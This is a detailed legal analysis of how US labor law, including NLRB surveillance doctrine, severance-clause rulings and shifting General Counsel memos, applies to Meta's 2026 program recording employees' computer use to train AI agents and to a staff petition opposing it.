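Carey's office wants a new test, with a return to the 2020 rule as a fallback. In *Counsel for the General Counsel’s Answering Brief to the Respondent’s Exceptions*, her staff lawyer Bandini proposes that a clause should be unlawful only if it explicitly waives Section 7 rights and is not narrowly tailored. Broad or ambiguous wording would no longer be enough to make a clause unlawful. Under that test, the doctor's confidentiality clause would be lawful, but her non-disparagement clause would be unlawful because the General Counsel's office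 reads part of it as a ban on helping other people with NLRB cases.

Meta's 2022 clauses were broad, but they would probably pass Carey's test because the agreement expressly allowed people to contact and assist the agency. They would probably also be lawful under the 2020 rule, unless the layoffs had been a cover for unlawful dismissals.

### What people laid off in 2026 can say about the monitoring

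The judge in *Prime Communications* explained that the Act's definition of "employee" includes former employees, so an engineer whom Meta laid off in May can still join her old colleagues' protest. If she did not sign a severance agreement, she may describe MCI to a reporter within the same limits that apply to current staff.

If she signed an agreement with the same clauses as in 2022, her position is less secure. A comment that MCI was intrusive would be "critical" of Meta's operations and so would breach the agreement as written. Under *McLaren Macomb*, Meta should not have offered her that clause, and she could file a charge. She could also argue that the clause was unenforceable if Meta sued her or demanded its money back. In *Kaiser Steel Corp. v. Mullins* (1982), the Supreme Court held that federal courts must consider that kind of defense before enforcing a promise that may violate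 labor law.

The law may change before anyone decides her case. The Board usually applies a new rule to cases already pending. That practice hurt Meta in 2024, when Gollin applied *McLaren Macomb* to agreements the company had drafted before that decision. It could now help Meta, because reversing the decision would probably undo his ruling and weaken any charge filed over a 2026 agreement. Regional offices must still prosecute under existing law, but Venable reads the withdrawal of the earlier memo as a sign that these clauses are not a priority.

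A former employee who signed a severance agreement and wants to take little risk could speak to the NLRB instead of the press. The 2022 agreement allowed that, and Carey's proposed test would still bar employers from paying workers to give up that right through a broad waiver. California law also restricts severance terms that stop people from disclosing workplace conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful, which could help someone who thinks MCI violated the state's privacy statutes. These protections offer little help to managers who count as supervisors.

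### How much the cases can show

| Case | How it ended, or where it stands | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Google dismissals | Settlements in 2021 and 2022 | 28 months from the first dismissals |
| Amazon dismissals | Settlement in 2021 | 17 months from the dismissals |
| SpaceX dismissals | Agency dropped the case in 2026 | 44 months from the first dismissals |
| Apple policies | Settlement in 2025 | More than 3 years from the first charge |
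| Apple store flyers | Board ruled against Apple in 2024; court overturned the ruling in 2025 | About 3 years |
| Meta severance agreements | Judge ruled against Meta in 2024; no reported Board ruling | 17 months to the judge's ruling; more than 45 months in all |

NLRB prosecutors have repeatedly treated protests by well-paid office staff without a union as worth pursuing, under General Counsels of both parties. The first Google complaint, for example, dates from the last weeks of the first Trump administration. This record is good evidence that a regional office would not find a Meta signer's charge unusual, but weak evidence about who would win, because the cases over firings ended before a ruling.

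None of the employers said that it had fired anyone for protesting. Google cited data security, Amazon its internal policies, and Apple confidentiality and deleted files. Meta would probably give a similar explanation if it disciplined an employee who was campaigning, which is a practical reason for employees to follow even minor rules about data and devices. Most of the people who lost their jobs were organizers or other prominent critics, and Amazon did not fire the thousands who signed the climate letter. Signing the MCI petition may therefore be less risky than writing it, though a handful of cases cannot establish that.

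These cases can't show how often tech companies retaliate or how often employees win. Reporters noticed them because the employers were famous and the employees were willing to speak publicly. There is usually no case when a company doesn't retaliate against a petition, or when a fired employee doesn't contest the dismissal.

Less prominent charges tend to get no press coverage, and some are dismissed. In a Seattle case, listed as NLRB's *Meta Platforms*, the agency dismissed a February 2025 charge after 14 months, and the dismissal was appealed. Another charge, filed in Manhattan in July 2024 and listed as NLRB's *Meta Platforms Inc*, was still open in 2026, with nothing else on the docket. Employees sometimes get a quicker result when only a company's rules are at issue. The NLRB's *Google* docket records a settlement in March 2025, seven months after the charge.

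A newer charge may concern the monitoring itself. On 18 May 2026, six days after the flyers appeared, the agency opened a case against Meta in Bellevue, Washington, under a category of coercive actions that includes surveillance. The NLRB's docket, also titled *Meta Platforms*, lists the case as open but doesn't describe the allegation, so it may have nothing to do with MCI.

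## When an employer's monitoring itself breaks the Act

The Act gives employees no general right to privacy at work. An employer can record every keystroke without violating the Act, unless the recording interferes with, restrains or coerces employees who use their Section 7 rights. The petition's warnings about Social Security numbers and health records therefore matter little to this question, which depends on whether Meta uses MCI, or seems to use it, to watch people protest.

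The Board held in *Guess?, Inc.* (2003) that Section 7 of the Act gives employees a right to keep their union activities confidential from their employer. Employees who think a manager is writing down names are less likely to take part. Most surveillance cases involve unions, but Section 8(a)(1) protects a petition without a union in the same way.

### What the Board treats as unlawful

Employers may observe protected activity that takes place openly on their property, such as when a manager walks through a cafeteria and sees employees handing out flyers. Observation becomes unlawful surveillance when the employer does something out of the ordinary to see the activity. In older cases that the Board still cites, supervisors followed union supporters into places they had not visited before, and a plant manager began watching one supporter more often and for longer.

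The NLRB's *National Captioning Institute, Inc.* (2019) is the closest case to Meta's situation. During a 2016 union drive at a nonprofit that captions television programs, a manager learned from an employee that colleagues had formed a private, invitation-only Facebook group. The manager then asked the same employee who belonged to it and what they were doing. The Board found this unlawful. It held that out-of-the-ordinary surveillance is itself a violation, even though the employer objected that it had not punished anyone because of the reports. The employer had also watched the group for weeks and given no business reason for doing so.

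Managers at the same company searched its in-house chat system. The president, Jill Toschi, testified that she first looked there because of a rumor that an employee planned to start a rival business. She found no such plan but did find messages supporting the union. She then had the IT manager run searches and write weekly summaries, and the chief executive suggested search terms such as "union" and "organize". The Board did not decide whether these searches were unlawful, because a second finding of surveillance would not have changed the remedy. One of the three members, Lauren McFerran, would have found them unlawful. All three treated the searches as evidence of hostility to the union when they ruled that the company had unlawfully disciplined and fired a union supporter.

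In *AdvancePierre Foods* (2018), the Board found that a food company had broken the Act by reviewing break-room security footage to observe employees handing out union literature. The cameras were already there, but the company's reason for reviewing the footage made the review unlawful. The D.C. Circuit denied the company's petition for review, but according to Justia's *AdvancePierre Foods, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2020), the dispute in court was about other violations and part of the remedy, so the court's decision adds little to the Board's ruling on surveillance.

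An employer can break the law by photographing a protest, even a public one. Quimbee's *F.W. Woolworth Co* describes off-duty store employees who stood outside the entrances during a labor dispute, handing customers leaflets and urging them to shop elsewhere. They did not block the doors, and they moved aside when a manager asked. The company photographed and videotaped them anyway. In its 1993 decision, the Board found a violation because pictures make employees fear reprisals. An employer needs a solid justification, such as evidence of misconduct, and not just a belief that something might happen.

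An employer can also break the Act without watching anybody, by creating an impression of surveillance. Under the NLRB's test in *Frontier Telephone of Rochester, Inc.* (2005), an employer does this if reasonable employees would assume from its words or actions that it had placed their protected activity under surveillance. The employee's own reaction does not decide the matter, and it is irrelevant whether the employer obtained its information lawfully.

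The Board found no violation of this kind in *Frontier*. Help-desk technicians at a telephone company had set up a Yahoo web page to discuss joining a union. A supervisor told two of them that he knew about the group and what a colleague had posted there. One of the two testified that this left him "a little intimidated". But another technician had shown the supervisor the post, nothing on the page restricted it to technicians, and the union had already filed publicly to represent them. The Board concluded that a reasonable employee would assume a colleague had passed the post on to the supervisor.

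The result was different in *Dignity Health* (2021), which involved an Arizona medical center. According to Labor Relations Update's *Employer Leaves Lasting Impression of Unlawful Surveillance* (2021), a supervisor told an employee that she knew about his union involvement but did not explain where or how she had learned of it. The Board found a violation. A manager who mentions an employee's protest is therefore safer if she says how she heard about it, provided the source was innocent.

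Finally, an employer may not introduce new monitoring because employees have begun to organize or protest. Abruzzo listed this rule as settled law in her 2022 memo. In a related case, *Southern Bakeries, LLC v. NLRB* (2017), the Eighth Circuit upheld a finding that a bakery had created an impression of surveillance by putting cameras in a break room where union representatives met employees.

### The covered camera at Stern Produce

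The most important recent court decision on these rules arose from a truck driver's lunch break at Stern Produce, a fruit and vegetable distributor in Phoenix. A union had been trying to organize the company's drivers and warehouse staff since about 2015. In 2019 the company fitted its trucks with a tracking system and two cameras, one facing the street and one facing the driver.

Jose Ruiz, a driver, openly supported the union. He had testified against the company in an earlier case, in which the Board found it had unlawfully questioned him and created the impression that it was watching his union activities. The company later failed to recall him from a pandemic layoff, and took him back in June 2021 as part of a settlement. On 13 July, he parked for lunch and covered the camera that faced him, because he considered lunch his own time. His manager, Nick Barr, sent him a text that included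 the words "you cant cover the camera it's against company rules". Ruiz replied hours later that it had been his lunchtime, and Barr never raised the subject again.

An administrative law judge dismissed the union's charge over the text. In NLRB's *Stern Produce Company* (2023), three Board members reversed the judge and found an unlawful impression of surveillance. They relied mainly on Barr's testimony that he had never texted a driver about a covered camera and that he checked the cameras only after a safety problem, an accident, hard braking or a long stop in an unusual place. None of these had occurred. The Board concluded that his sudden interest in Ruiz was out of the ordinary, and that a union supporter whom the company had mistreated before would take it as a search for signs of union activity. The Board did not think it mattered that Ruiz was doing nothing for the union in his cab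 that day.

The D.C. Circuit rejected this finding in March 2024 in *Stern Produce Company, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*. Judge Randolph's opinion opens with the maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The court kept the Board's test for an impression of surveillance but held that the Board had misapplied it.

The court's main correction was that the test depends on what a reasonable employee would assume. Ruiz admitted that he knew nothing about Barr's usual practice, so Barr's departure from it could not have alarmed him. Ruiz did know, or should have known, that the driver manual required cameras to stay on "at all times" and that the handbook told drivers to expect no privacy in company vehicles. The Board had replied that the manual did not mention covering a camera during a break, but the court called that "nonsense". In the court's view, a driver who knows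 that the company can watch him at any time and for any reason has no cause to think that one instance is about the union.

The court also said that a violation requires coercion. Section 8(a)(1) forbids employers to "interfere with, restrain, or coerce", and the court accused the Board of stretching those words over several decades to cover a tendency to coerce, then the impression of surveillance, and finally anything unusual. One polite text that did not mention the union was not enough to show coercion. The cases the Board had cited involved much more intensive or prolonged observation. Ruiz's history with the company did not change the result, because earlier violations do not make every later contact with a manager suspicious.

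The court was right that the test concerns the employee's view, but under its ruling, the more broadly an employer warns that it may be watching, the harder it is for employees to show that a particular act of monitoring created an unlawful impression of surveillance. A handbook warning can make an ambiguous message from a manager look routine, although it can't make searching for organizers lawful.

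Earlier that month, the D.C. Circuit (2024) decided *NCRNC v. NLRB*, about a rehabilitation center where managers spent more time among the staff during a union drive. One employee testified that colleagues called it a "witch hunt". Littler, a law firm that represents employers, reads the decision as allowing managers to hand out flyers and observe how employees react, as long as they do not threaten or intimidate anyone. It still advises employers to avoid "atypical monitoring".

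Meta could appeal any loss before the Board to the D.C. Circuit, so a charge about MCI would need more evidence than a single ambiguous remark.

### Why MCI's existence is hard to attack

Meta announced MCI on 21 April 2026, three weeks before the flyers appeared, so it cannot have introduced the program in response to them. It also gave a business reason unrelated to protest and told employees that the recording would take place. There is no public evidence that Meta wanted to use MCI to monitor discontent about the planned layoffs, although employees had been angry about them for months. A tool that collects mouse movements from staff across the country would also be an odd way to do that.

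The best argument against the program as a whole is that, whatever its purpose, it discourages protest. An engineer who knows that the tool can capture her messages may decide not to write to a colleague about the petition. That argument has some merit, and *Stern Produce* is only a partial answer to it. The D.C. Circuit stressed in that case that no union activity had ever taken place in the cab of a truck with a driver alone on the road, whereas Meta's employees do much of their talking on their laptops.

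But under current law, monitoring is not unlawful just because it has a general chilling effect. The Board has never adopted Abruzzo's proposal to presume that sufficiently intrusive monitoring is unlawful. Even in *Purple Communications*, the 2014 decision that briefly gave employees a right to use company email for protest, the Board said employers could keep monitoring their systems as long as they did nothing out of the ordinary, such as watching more closely during an organizing campaign or focusing on activists. A charge against MCI would therefore have to concern how Meta used the tool.

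### If the tool captures messages about the petition

MCI has very probably recorded engineers discussing the petition in a work chat, because the messages Meta admits capturing include those in Google's chat service, according to TechSpot.

Capturing the conversation is probably lawful by itself, because the tool records everything in that application and nobody at Meta had to do anything unusual to obtain it. The same is true of an automatic screenshot that happens to show the petition's website. Although the screenshot is a picture of protected activity, MCI takes screenshots regardless of what is on the screen, whereas the Woolworth managers chose to point a camera at protesters.

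The June security failure slightly weakens Meta's position, because managers were among the people who could open the recordings. A manager who used that access to read what her team had written about the petition could be engaging in surveillance, even though leaving the databases open by mistake was not.

### If a manager searches the data for signers

This is the clearest violation of the four. A manager who searched MCI recordings for the word "petition" to find out who was organizing would be doing what AdvancePierre did with its security footage. The search would look worse because Meta has told employees that it uses the data only to train models, so it would depart from the company's stated practice as well as from any normal use of the tool. If Meta has a general policy that it may inspect anything on a work computer, it would cite that policy, but the policy would not give it the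 right to search for organizers.

Reading the petition would be lawful because people signed it with their names and job titles, and an employer may look at what employees choose to publish. Searching the recordings could reveal much more, such as who drafted the petition, who put out the flyers and who was still undecided.

Meta probably would not break the Act if an investigator came across a message about the petition while searching for something else, such as leaked source code. *National Captioning Institute* suggests that an employer risks breaking the Act when its searches go beyond their business reason. Toschi gave a business reason for her first search, but it could not explain weeks of further searches for the word "union".

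Meta's use of ordinary security cameras could raise a similar problem. If Meta reviewed footage to identify who left flyers on the vending machines, the case would closely resemble *AdvancePierre*. Meta could more easily justify checking who left them in meeting rooms if it had a valid rule against leafleting there and normally used footage to enforce such rules.

Two legal doubts remain. In 2019 the Board left open the question of chat searches, so an employee would be relying on the reasoning of the video case rather than a ruling about text. Also, two of the three members in *National Captioning Institute*, John Ring and Marvin Kaplan, questioned the long-standing rule that surveillance can be unlawful even if no employee knows about it, because they could not see how an employer coerces people who are unaware that it is watching. They did not need to decide the point, because the employee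 who reported on the Facebook group knew about the surveillance. If the current Board adopted their view, a search of MCI data might be lawful as long as no employee knew about it.

Secrecy is also a practical obstacle, because an employee cannot file a charge over a search she doesn't know about. Meta promised to separate the recordings from employees' identities, but it might still be able to search them by keyword, and people often name each other in messages.

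### If a manager hints at having seen the messages

Suppose an engineer tells one colleague in a private chat that she helped write the petition. The next day her manager says, "I know what you've been working on with that petition," without explaining how he knows. A reasonable employee whose screen is being recorded would probably assume that he had read her messages. That is enough for a violation under *Dignity Health*, even if he was bluffing or had heard it from the colleague.

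The same remark to someone who had only signed the petition would be much safer for Meta. Her name is on a public list, so the obvious explanation is that he read it there. This follows the reasoning in *Frontier*, where the campaign was already public and any member of the group could have passed on a post.

A remark that never mentions the petition makes an even weaker case. If the manager told the engineer to stop pausing MCI so often because it was against the rules, the case would look like *Stern Produce*, and the D.C. Circuit would probably side with Meta. A direct reference to both the tool and the protest would be hard to defend in any court. In *Mek Arden* (2017), the Board found that an employer violated the Act by saying that voice-activated security cameras were monitoring union activity, and the D.C. Circuit enforced that decision.

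### If the tracking expands after the flyers

If Meta had started recording more because of the flyers, the fact that it announced MCI first would no longer have helped it. The general rule against new monitoring in response to protest would cover expanding an old tool as well as buying a new one. The legality of the expansion would depend on Meta's motive, and timing would be important evidence.

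Little in the public record suggests that this happened. The report that MCI covered more than 200 apps and websites dates from 29 May, after the flyers, but it does not show that the list had grown since April. In June, Meta loosened the monitoring by letting employees pause the tool.

The issue could return if Meta restarts the program. Adding a design application to the list because Meta's agents perform badly at design work would be lawful, especially if documents from before 12 May show that Meta had planned it. Meta would find it very difficult to argue that AI training was its reason if it added the website that hosts the petition, recorded only the teams with the most signers, or took the pause button away from people who had complained in public.

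An employer that pays for this kind of surveillance may also have to report the spending to the Labor Department. Federal law generally requires employers to report what they spend on obtaining information about employees' activities in connection with a labor dispute. That could include money spent on finding out who was behind a petition, but it would not include money spent on training AI models.

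### Does asking for an exemption expose dissenters?

Employees who want to avoid the recording altogether have to apply for an exemption. The company learns from each application that a named employee objects to being recorded. An employee who has kept her opinion of MCI to herself may reasonably hesitate to apply.

The Board limits employers' power to make employees reveal whether they support a union. In *Allegheny Ludlum Corp.* (2001), a steel company making an anti-union video told employees to say so if they did not want to appear in it. The Board treated this as an unlawful poll because employees had to make a visible choice that showed whether they supported the union.

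An MCI exemption form resembles that choice, but it probably does not break the Act. Employees may apply for many reasons, such as handling legal files, messaging a doctor, or running out of home internet data, so Meta can infer little from an application about what someone thinks of the petition. The employees at Allegheny Ludlum, by contrast, could hardly decline to appear in an antiunion video without revealing their views on the union.

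Meta could violate the Act by how it uses the form. It should not ask applicants whether they signed the petition, or refuse signers exemptions that it grants to others in the same position. Keeping a list of applicants to identify critics would also be legally risky. At National Captioning Institute, a manager sent the president an email headed "Background on those who signed union letter", with mostly negative remarks about their attitude and performance, and the Board used it as evidence of hostility.

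An applicant who gives a purely personal reason reveals the least, but giving that reason is not concerted activity. Repeating the petition's objection makes protection much more likely but reveals the applicant's position to Meta. Someone who has already signed the petition under her own name loses little by repeating its objection.

### What a union would change

The rules described so far apply only when monitoring is linked to protest. In a unionized workplace, the employer must also bargain with the union before introducing this kind of monitoring, even if it has no link to protest and the employer's motives are innocent.

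The Board established in *Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1997) that the company had to bargain over its use of hidden cameras. An employee had found one in the air vent of a men's restroom, and the company said it used such cameras to deal with theft and misconduct. The Board compared them to drug tests, medical examinations and lie-detector tests, which also affect whether people keep their jobs.

The Board applied the rule again in *Anheuser-Busch* (2004). According to Hall Approved's *Brewers & Maltsters, Local Union No. 6 v. National Labor Relations Board*, security staff at a brewery found a table, chairs and mattress-sized foam pads in a room that housed elevator motors, and suspected that employees were using drugs there. In May 1998 the company hid a pinhole camera facing the stairs to the room. The company had a good reason to investigate, but it broke the law by failing to bargain first,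 and the D.C. Circuit upheld that part of the ruling in 2005. The Board refused to undo the discipline of the employees the company had caught because they had committed the misconduct, and it kept to that position in 2007 after the court asked for a better explanation.

A union would have a strong case that MCI is a working condition, because Meta chose to take training data from its own staff, on the computers they must use, when it could buy or commission the data elsewhere. Meta would argue that MCI is a core business decision, which bargaining law leaves to management, and choosing how to train an AI model does look more like such a decision than hiding a camera in a restroom does. Even if the decision to build AI agents belonged to Meta alone, Meta would have to bargain over the effects on employees.

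A union would most immediately help Meta's staff find out what MCI collects, which they have had to piece together from log files and leaked documents. It could demand to know what the tool records, who can open the data and how long Meta keeps it, and Meta would have to answer requests relevant to bargaining. The union could then press for the protections the petition asked for, such as a real right to opt out, a ban on using the data in performance reviews, and deletion of what Meta has already collected. If Meta agreed to those terms in a contract, the union could enforce them, whereas Meta can change its present assurances.

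The right to bargain would not let a union veto monitoring. If the two sides negotiated in good faith and reached a genuine deadlock, Meta could generally put its final offer into effect. A contract might also contain a broad clause that left monitoring to management. A union would represent only the bargaining unit that chose it, so a vote to unionize by engineers in one office would not stop Meta from recording everyone else.

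Meta did not have to bargain over MCI's launch in April 2026 because its US staff had no union, and a later union vote would not make the launch unlawful. If employees voted for a union while MCI was still suspended, the union could argue that restarting it was a change Meta had to bargain over first. Meta would reply that it was only resuming an existing practice. The union would probably have the stronger argument if the program had been off for many months or if Meta brought it back in a different form.

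## How federal regulators changed course on electronic monitoring, 2022 to 2026

Under current law, Meta can record its employees' computer use as long as it does not direct the recording at protest. On 31 October 2022, the NLRB's chief prosecutor, General Counsel Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed a stricter rule in memo GC 23-02. The Board would have treated sufficiently intrusive monitoring as presumptively unlawful, even if the employer had no interest in protest. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025. The Board had never ruled on the proposal, so it was never law, and it has not been enforcement policy since the withdrawal.

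### What the memo called settled law

Abruzzo committed to enforcing existing Board law "vigorously" against new workplace technology and to asking the Board to adopt a new test. She named keyloggers and programs that take screenshots throughout the day, so she had software like MCI in mind.

Most of what she described as settled was the existing doctrine on surveillance and the impression of surveillance. She also listed some practices that have less to do with watching a protest:

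- giving employees personality tests designed to show how likely they are to seek a union
- separating union supporters or discontented employees from their colleagues to stop them organizing
- applying quotas or efficiency standards selectively to get rid of union supporters
- letting software reject job applicants or discipline employees because of their protected activity

Parts of this list were less settled than she suggested. On personality tests, she cited a case about a construction company that asked a job applicant about union membership and the *Allegheny Ludlum* case about appearing in an antiunion video. She wrote that a software vendor could share liability for a biased algorithm, but cited a case about a consultant who had acted as an employer's agent. It is sensible to extend the older decisions in these ways, but a judge would still have to agree to do so.

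The point about software could matter to the employees who are suing Meta for allegedly using monitoring to choose people for layoffs. Choosing people this way would violate the Act only if the selection depended on protected activity. If a program chose an engineer for a layoff because she had signed the petition, Meta could not escape liability by showing that no manager made the choice.

### The test Abruzzo proposed

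Existing doctrine mostly concerns whether an employer targeted protected activity or seemed to. Abruzzo was concerned that constant monitoring could prevent such activity from starting. She based her argument on two rights that the Board and the courts already recognized, the right to talk with coworkers at work about organizing and the right to keep that organizing confidential from the employer. Employees whose every message and movement is recorded may be unable to exercise both. If the monitoring continues through breaks and after hours, they may have nowhere to discuss organizing privately.

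She therefore planned to ask the Board to adopt a test with four steps:

1. The Board would look at all of the employer's surveillance and management practices together. If they would tend to interfere with protected activity by a reasonable employee, or prevent it, the Board would presume a violation.
2. The employer could answer by proving that its practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate business need, meaning that it could not meet the need in a way less damaging to employees' rights.
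3. If the employer proved that, the Board would weigh the business need against the employees' rights. The employer could still lose.
4. If the business need prevailed, the monitoring could continue, but the employer would have to tell employees which technologies it used, why it used them and what it did with the information. It could keep the monitoring secret only by showing that special circumstances required secrecy.

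This resembles the *Stericycle* test for written workplace rules, but it is harder on employers because it adds a balancing step. Under *Stericycle*, an employer wins once it has proved the equivalent of step 2.

### How MCI would have fared

MCI as Meta launched it in April 2026 would probably have triggered the presumption. It recorded keystrokes and screens across a long list of applications, captured private messages, and could not be turned off. A reasonable employee might well avoid writing to a colleague about a grievance under those conditions. Meta could reply that the program evidently did not deter the more than 1,800 people who signed a petition during or after it. That is relevant evidence, but the proposed test was whether the monitoring would tend to deter employees, and a count of signatures leaves out anyone too nervous to sign.

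Meta would have had more trouble showing that its monitoring was narrowly tailored. Training AI agents is a legitimate business need, and Meta could argue that it needs recordings of ordinary work because volunteers performing set tasks would behave differently. That would justify recording some employees doing some of their work, but it would not explain why the tool had to cover messaging applications or why nobody could opt out. The pauses and exemptions Meta introduced in June suggest that a less intrusive version was workable from the start.

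If Meta had nevertheless passed that step, the result of the balancing would be hard to predict, because Abruzzo did not say how much weight to give each side's interests. Meta would have met much of the disclosure requirement, since it announced the program, gave its reason and answered questions in a staff document. But by September it had not explained how it had used the data already collected, which is one of the things Abruzzo wanted employers to disclose.

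A voluntary version of MCI that left out messages would have had a much better chance. Employees who can decline to be recorded have less reason to fear that their employer will see what they write to colleagues.

### Employers' objections

Law firms that represent employers attacked the proposal within days. The most detailed criticism, Fisher Phillips' *NLRB General Counsel Announces Plans to Crack Down on Workplace Monitoring Practices* (2022), objected that the test would apply to neutral practices regardless of the employer's intent. The firm argued that existing law was aimed at employers who target protected activity. Under the new test, a company could violate the Act with a security camera installed to prevent theft, even if no employee had ever thought of organizing.

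Abruzzo answered that an employer's right to manage has never been unlimited. She relied on *Republic Aviation*, where the Supreme Court approved limits on an ordinary no-soliciting rule because of its effect on employees. The Act also forbids employers to "interfere with" employees' rights, and interference does not always require a bad motive. This is a good answer to the claim that intent must matter, but a weaker defense of a presumption, because a no-soliciting rule directly forbids protected activity and a camera does not.

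Fisher Phillips also exaggerated when it called the test "virtually impossible for employers to pass". A delivery company whose cameras save footage only after a crash or hard braking could probably show that it had chosen a narrow way to deal with a real safety problem. It might not even face the presumption, which Abruzzo would have applied only to practices that tend to interfere with protected activity. The firm wrongly read the presumption as covering any form of electronic monitoring.

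The memo's vagueness was a more serious problem. Epstein Becker Green's *Following the Recent Regulatory Trends, NLRB General Counsel Seeks to Limit Employers’* (2022) pointed out that Abruzzo gave no standard for deciding when business needs outweigh employees' rights, or what would count as special circumstances. Morgan Lewis' *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management* (2022) described the memo as so uncertain that employers could reasonably consider a coordinated response premature. The Board often works out broad standards case by case, as it did with the special circumstances that can justify a ban on soliciting, but a company has to decide whether to install software before those cases are decided.

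Steven Suflas, a lawyer at Holland & Hart, raised a different objection in an interview for DirectEmployers' *OFCCP Week in Review* (2022). He argued that monitoring does not make employees afraid to use their rights under the Act, because most of them have never heard of it. But an employee who does not know about Section 7 can still hesitate to criticize her manager in a chat that the company records.

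The same article, summarizing Suflas, says the NLRB has jurisdiction over only 6.1% of the workforce. That figure was the share of private-sector workers who belonged to a union in 2021, and the Act also covers workers who don't belong to one.

### Did anyone ever use the test?

Abruzzo needed a suitable case to propose the test to the Board. She told regional offices to send cases about intrusive monitoring to the Division of Advice, the headquarters lawyers who guide those offices on difficult or novel questions. A later memo repeated the instruction, according to Seyfarth Shaw.

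The clearest attempt to use her theory was a charge the Missouri Workers Center filed over an Amazon warehouse in St. Peters, Missouri, alleging that the company's "intrusive algorithms" and surveillance interfered with Section 7 rights. People's World's *Missouri Amazon workers file charges, say company tramples on right to organize* describes the charge as the first of its kind and reports that the workers based it on Abruzzo's memo. They argued that constant tracking and the speed of the work left nearly 4,000 people with no time to organize. The case fit the test better than MCI does, because Amazon allegedly used the tracking to set the pace of work as well as to observe it.

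The filing was only a charge, though People's World calls it a "complaint". The docket, NLRB's *14-CA-342618* (2024), shows that the center filed it on 20 May 2024. The case was still open that autumn, and the docket listed no complaint from the agency. No complaint in any other case is known to have relied on the proposed test, and the Board never ruled on the test.

Timing is part of the explanation. If People's World is right that the Amazon charge was the first, it came almost 19 months after the memo and eight months before Abruzzo lost her job. A contested case rarely gets from a charge to a Board decision in eight months.

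In *Stern Produce*, the case about the driver who covered his truck's camera, the Board found that one text message to one union supporter created an unlawful impression of surveillance. It relied on a doctrine that Judge Randolph traces back through decades of Board decisions. It did not presume that the camera system was unlawful or ask whether the system was narrowly tailored. *NLRB's Recent Move to Reduce Employers' Ability to Monitor Employee Productivity*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, reports that the NLRB adopted Abruzzo's position and applied it in the case, but Judge Randolph's opinion does not support that.

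The case still suggests that the D.C. Circuit might have been skeptical of Abruzzo's test. The court found that calling one text message coercive stretched the word "coerce" too far. It would probably have been more skeptical of a presumption that monitoring can be coercive without any link to protest.

### The withdrawal in February 2025

President Trump fired Abruzzo on 27 January 2025 (Bradley, *The NLRB's 2025 U-Turn*, 2025), and William Cowen was appointed Acting General Counsel on 3 February (McNees, *NLRB 2025 Year-End Review*). On 14 February, Cowen issued GC 25-05, which withdrew more than two dozen of Abruzzo's memos, including the one on monitoring.

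In *Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda*, Cowen (2025) attributed the rescissions to workload. He wrote that the agency's backlog was no longer sustainable and that "if we attempt to accomplish everything, we risk accomplishing nothing". He mentioned monitoring only in the title of Abruzzo's memo and did not criticize her legal reasoning on it. The backlog was real, and dropping an experimental theory saves lawyers' time. But workload can't fully explain his choice of memos, most of which set out policies that employers had opposed.

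Cowen withdrew some memos "pending further guidance", which implied that replacements might follow. He withdrew the monitoring memo outright, along with a 2021 memo calling for vigorous enforcement of the law on mutual aid or protection. The withdrawal of the 2021 memo may matter more to the Meta petitioners, because it suggests less enthusiasm for new arguments about which group protests the law covers.

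Since the withdrawal, regional offices have had no instruction to look for cases that could bring the four-step test before the Board. An employee cannot easily make the argument herself, because the General Counsel controls the legal theory of a case. But the withdrawal changed no Board or court decision, and a future General Counsel could revive the proposal.

A judge still applied the older law later in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Company Must Bargain Over Security Cameras, NLRB Judge Says* (2025) reports that Administrative Law Judge Michael Rosas ruled against InfraSource Services, a construction company that had put cameras in its vehicles without bargaining with two unions. Rosas relied on the duty to bargain, which does not depend on Abruzzo's memo and does not help employees without a union.

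The NLRB's *General Counsel Memos* lists the 2022 memo as rescinded on 14 February 2025, so news reports that present its position as the agency's current policy are wrong. The mistake is easy to make because the NLRB's original announcement of the memo was still on its website in March 2026. Some summaries also confuse the memo's proposal with a legal duty. Holland & Knight (2025), for example, says the memo took the position that employers "were required to disclose" their monitoring tools, but Abruzzo had only promised to ask the Board for such a requirement.

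### A year without a working Board

The president fired Abruzzo and Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member of the Board, on the same day. That left the Board with two members, one fewer than it needs to decide cases. Court orders briefly returned Wilcox to her seat in the spring, but for most of 2025 the Board could not issue decisions. Regional offices kept investigating charges and judges kept holding hearings, so cases awaiting a Board decision accumulated.

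According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *2026 NLRB Update* (2026), the Senate confirmed two Republican Board members, Scott Mayer and James Murphy, and Crystal Carey as General Counsel on 18 December 2025, and all three took office on 7 January 2026. The Democratic member David Prouty was still serving, so the Board again had a quorum.

The Board had only two Republican members, so it did not yet have the three votes customarily needed to overrule precedent. Morgan Lewis' *The Board Is Back* (2025) predicted that reversals would be difficult until a third Republican joined, and that Carey's office would change course sooner than the Board.

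The Senate confirmed the third Republican, James Macy, on 7 August 2026, along with Prouty, who received a second term. Jackson Lewis reports that Macy was sworn in that day, while Davis Wright Tremaine dates his appointment to 17 August. Jackson Lewis expects the 3-1 majority to last until at least 16 December 2027. The majority first used its new power in September, in *Lion Elastomers*.

Future majorities may change faster. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the president must be able to remove officers who exercise executive power. Troutman Pepper Locke expects the same reasoning to defeat Wilcox's challenge to her removal. If it does, a new president will be able to replace members before their terms expire, although the Senate will still have to confirm the replacements. Employees would then have even less reason to assume that a favorable precedent will survive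 an election.

### Crystal Carey's three memos

New General Counsels usually begin by listing the precedents they want to challenge and ordering regional offices to send in cases that raise them. Carey (2026) declined to do so in her January memo GC 26-02, *Operational Priorities to Ensure Consistent, Fair, and Timely Case Resolution Across Regions*, writing that her priority was "to address the backlog of cases, not add to it". Regional offices must still send the Division of Advice any case that involves a novel legal theory or is not covered by existing Board law. A charge claiming that MCI is unlawful simply because it is intrusive would probably have to be sent there, but the Division's lawyers no longer have instructions to promote that theory.

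Regional offices had asked whether Cowen's withdrawals, including that of the monitoring memo, were still in force. In *Case Handling Guidance* (GC 26-03), a February memo, Carey (2026) confirmed that they were. She added that her office would no longer ask the Board to revisit *Caesars Entertainment*, the decision that lets employers restrict company email to business use. Her office is therefore not trying to restore Meta employees' right to organize on the company's internal systems.

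The same memo lowers the priority of cases that challenge a written rule the employer has not enforced and that has had no demonstrated effect on employees. Carey wants regional offices to settle these cases quickly and to pursue only obvious violations, such as a ban on discussing wages. A charge that challenged only a sentence in Meta's policies reserving the right to monitor all computer use would get little attention, but the lower priority would not apply if there were evidence that a manager had used MCI to look for petitioners.

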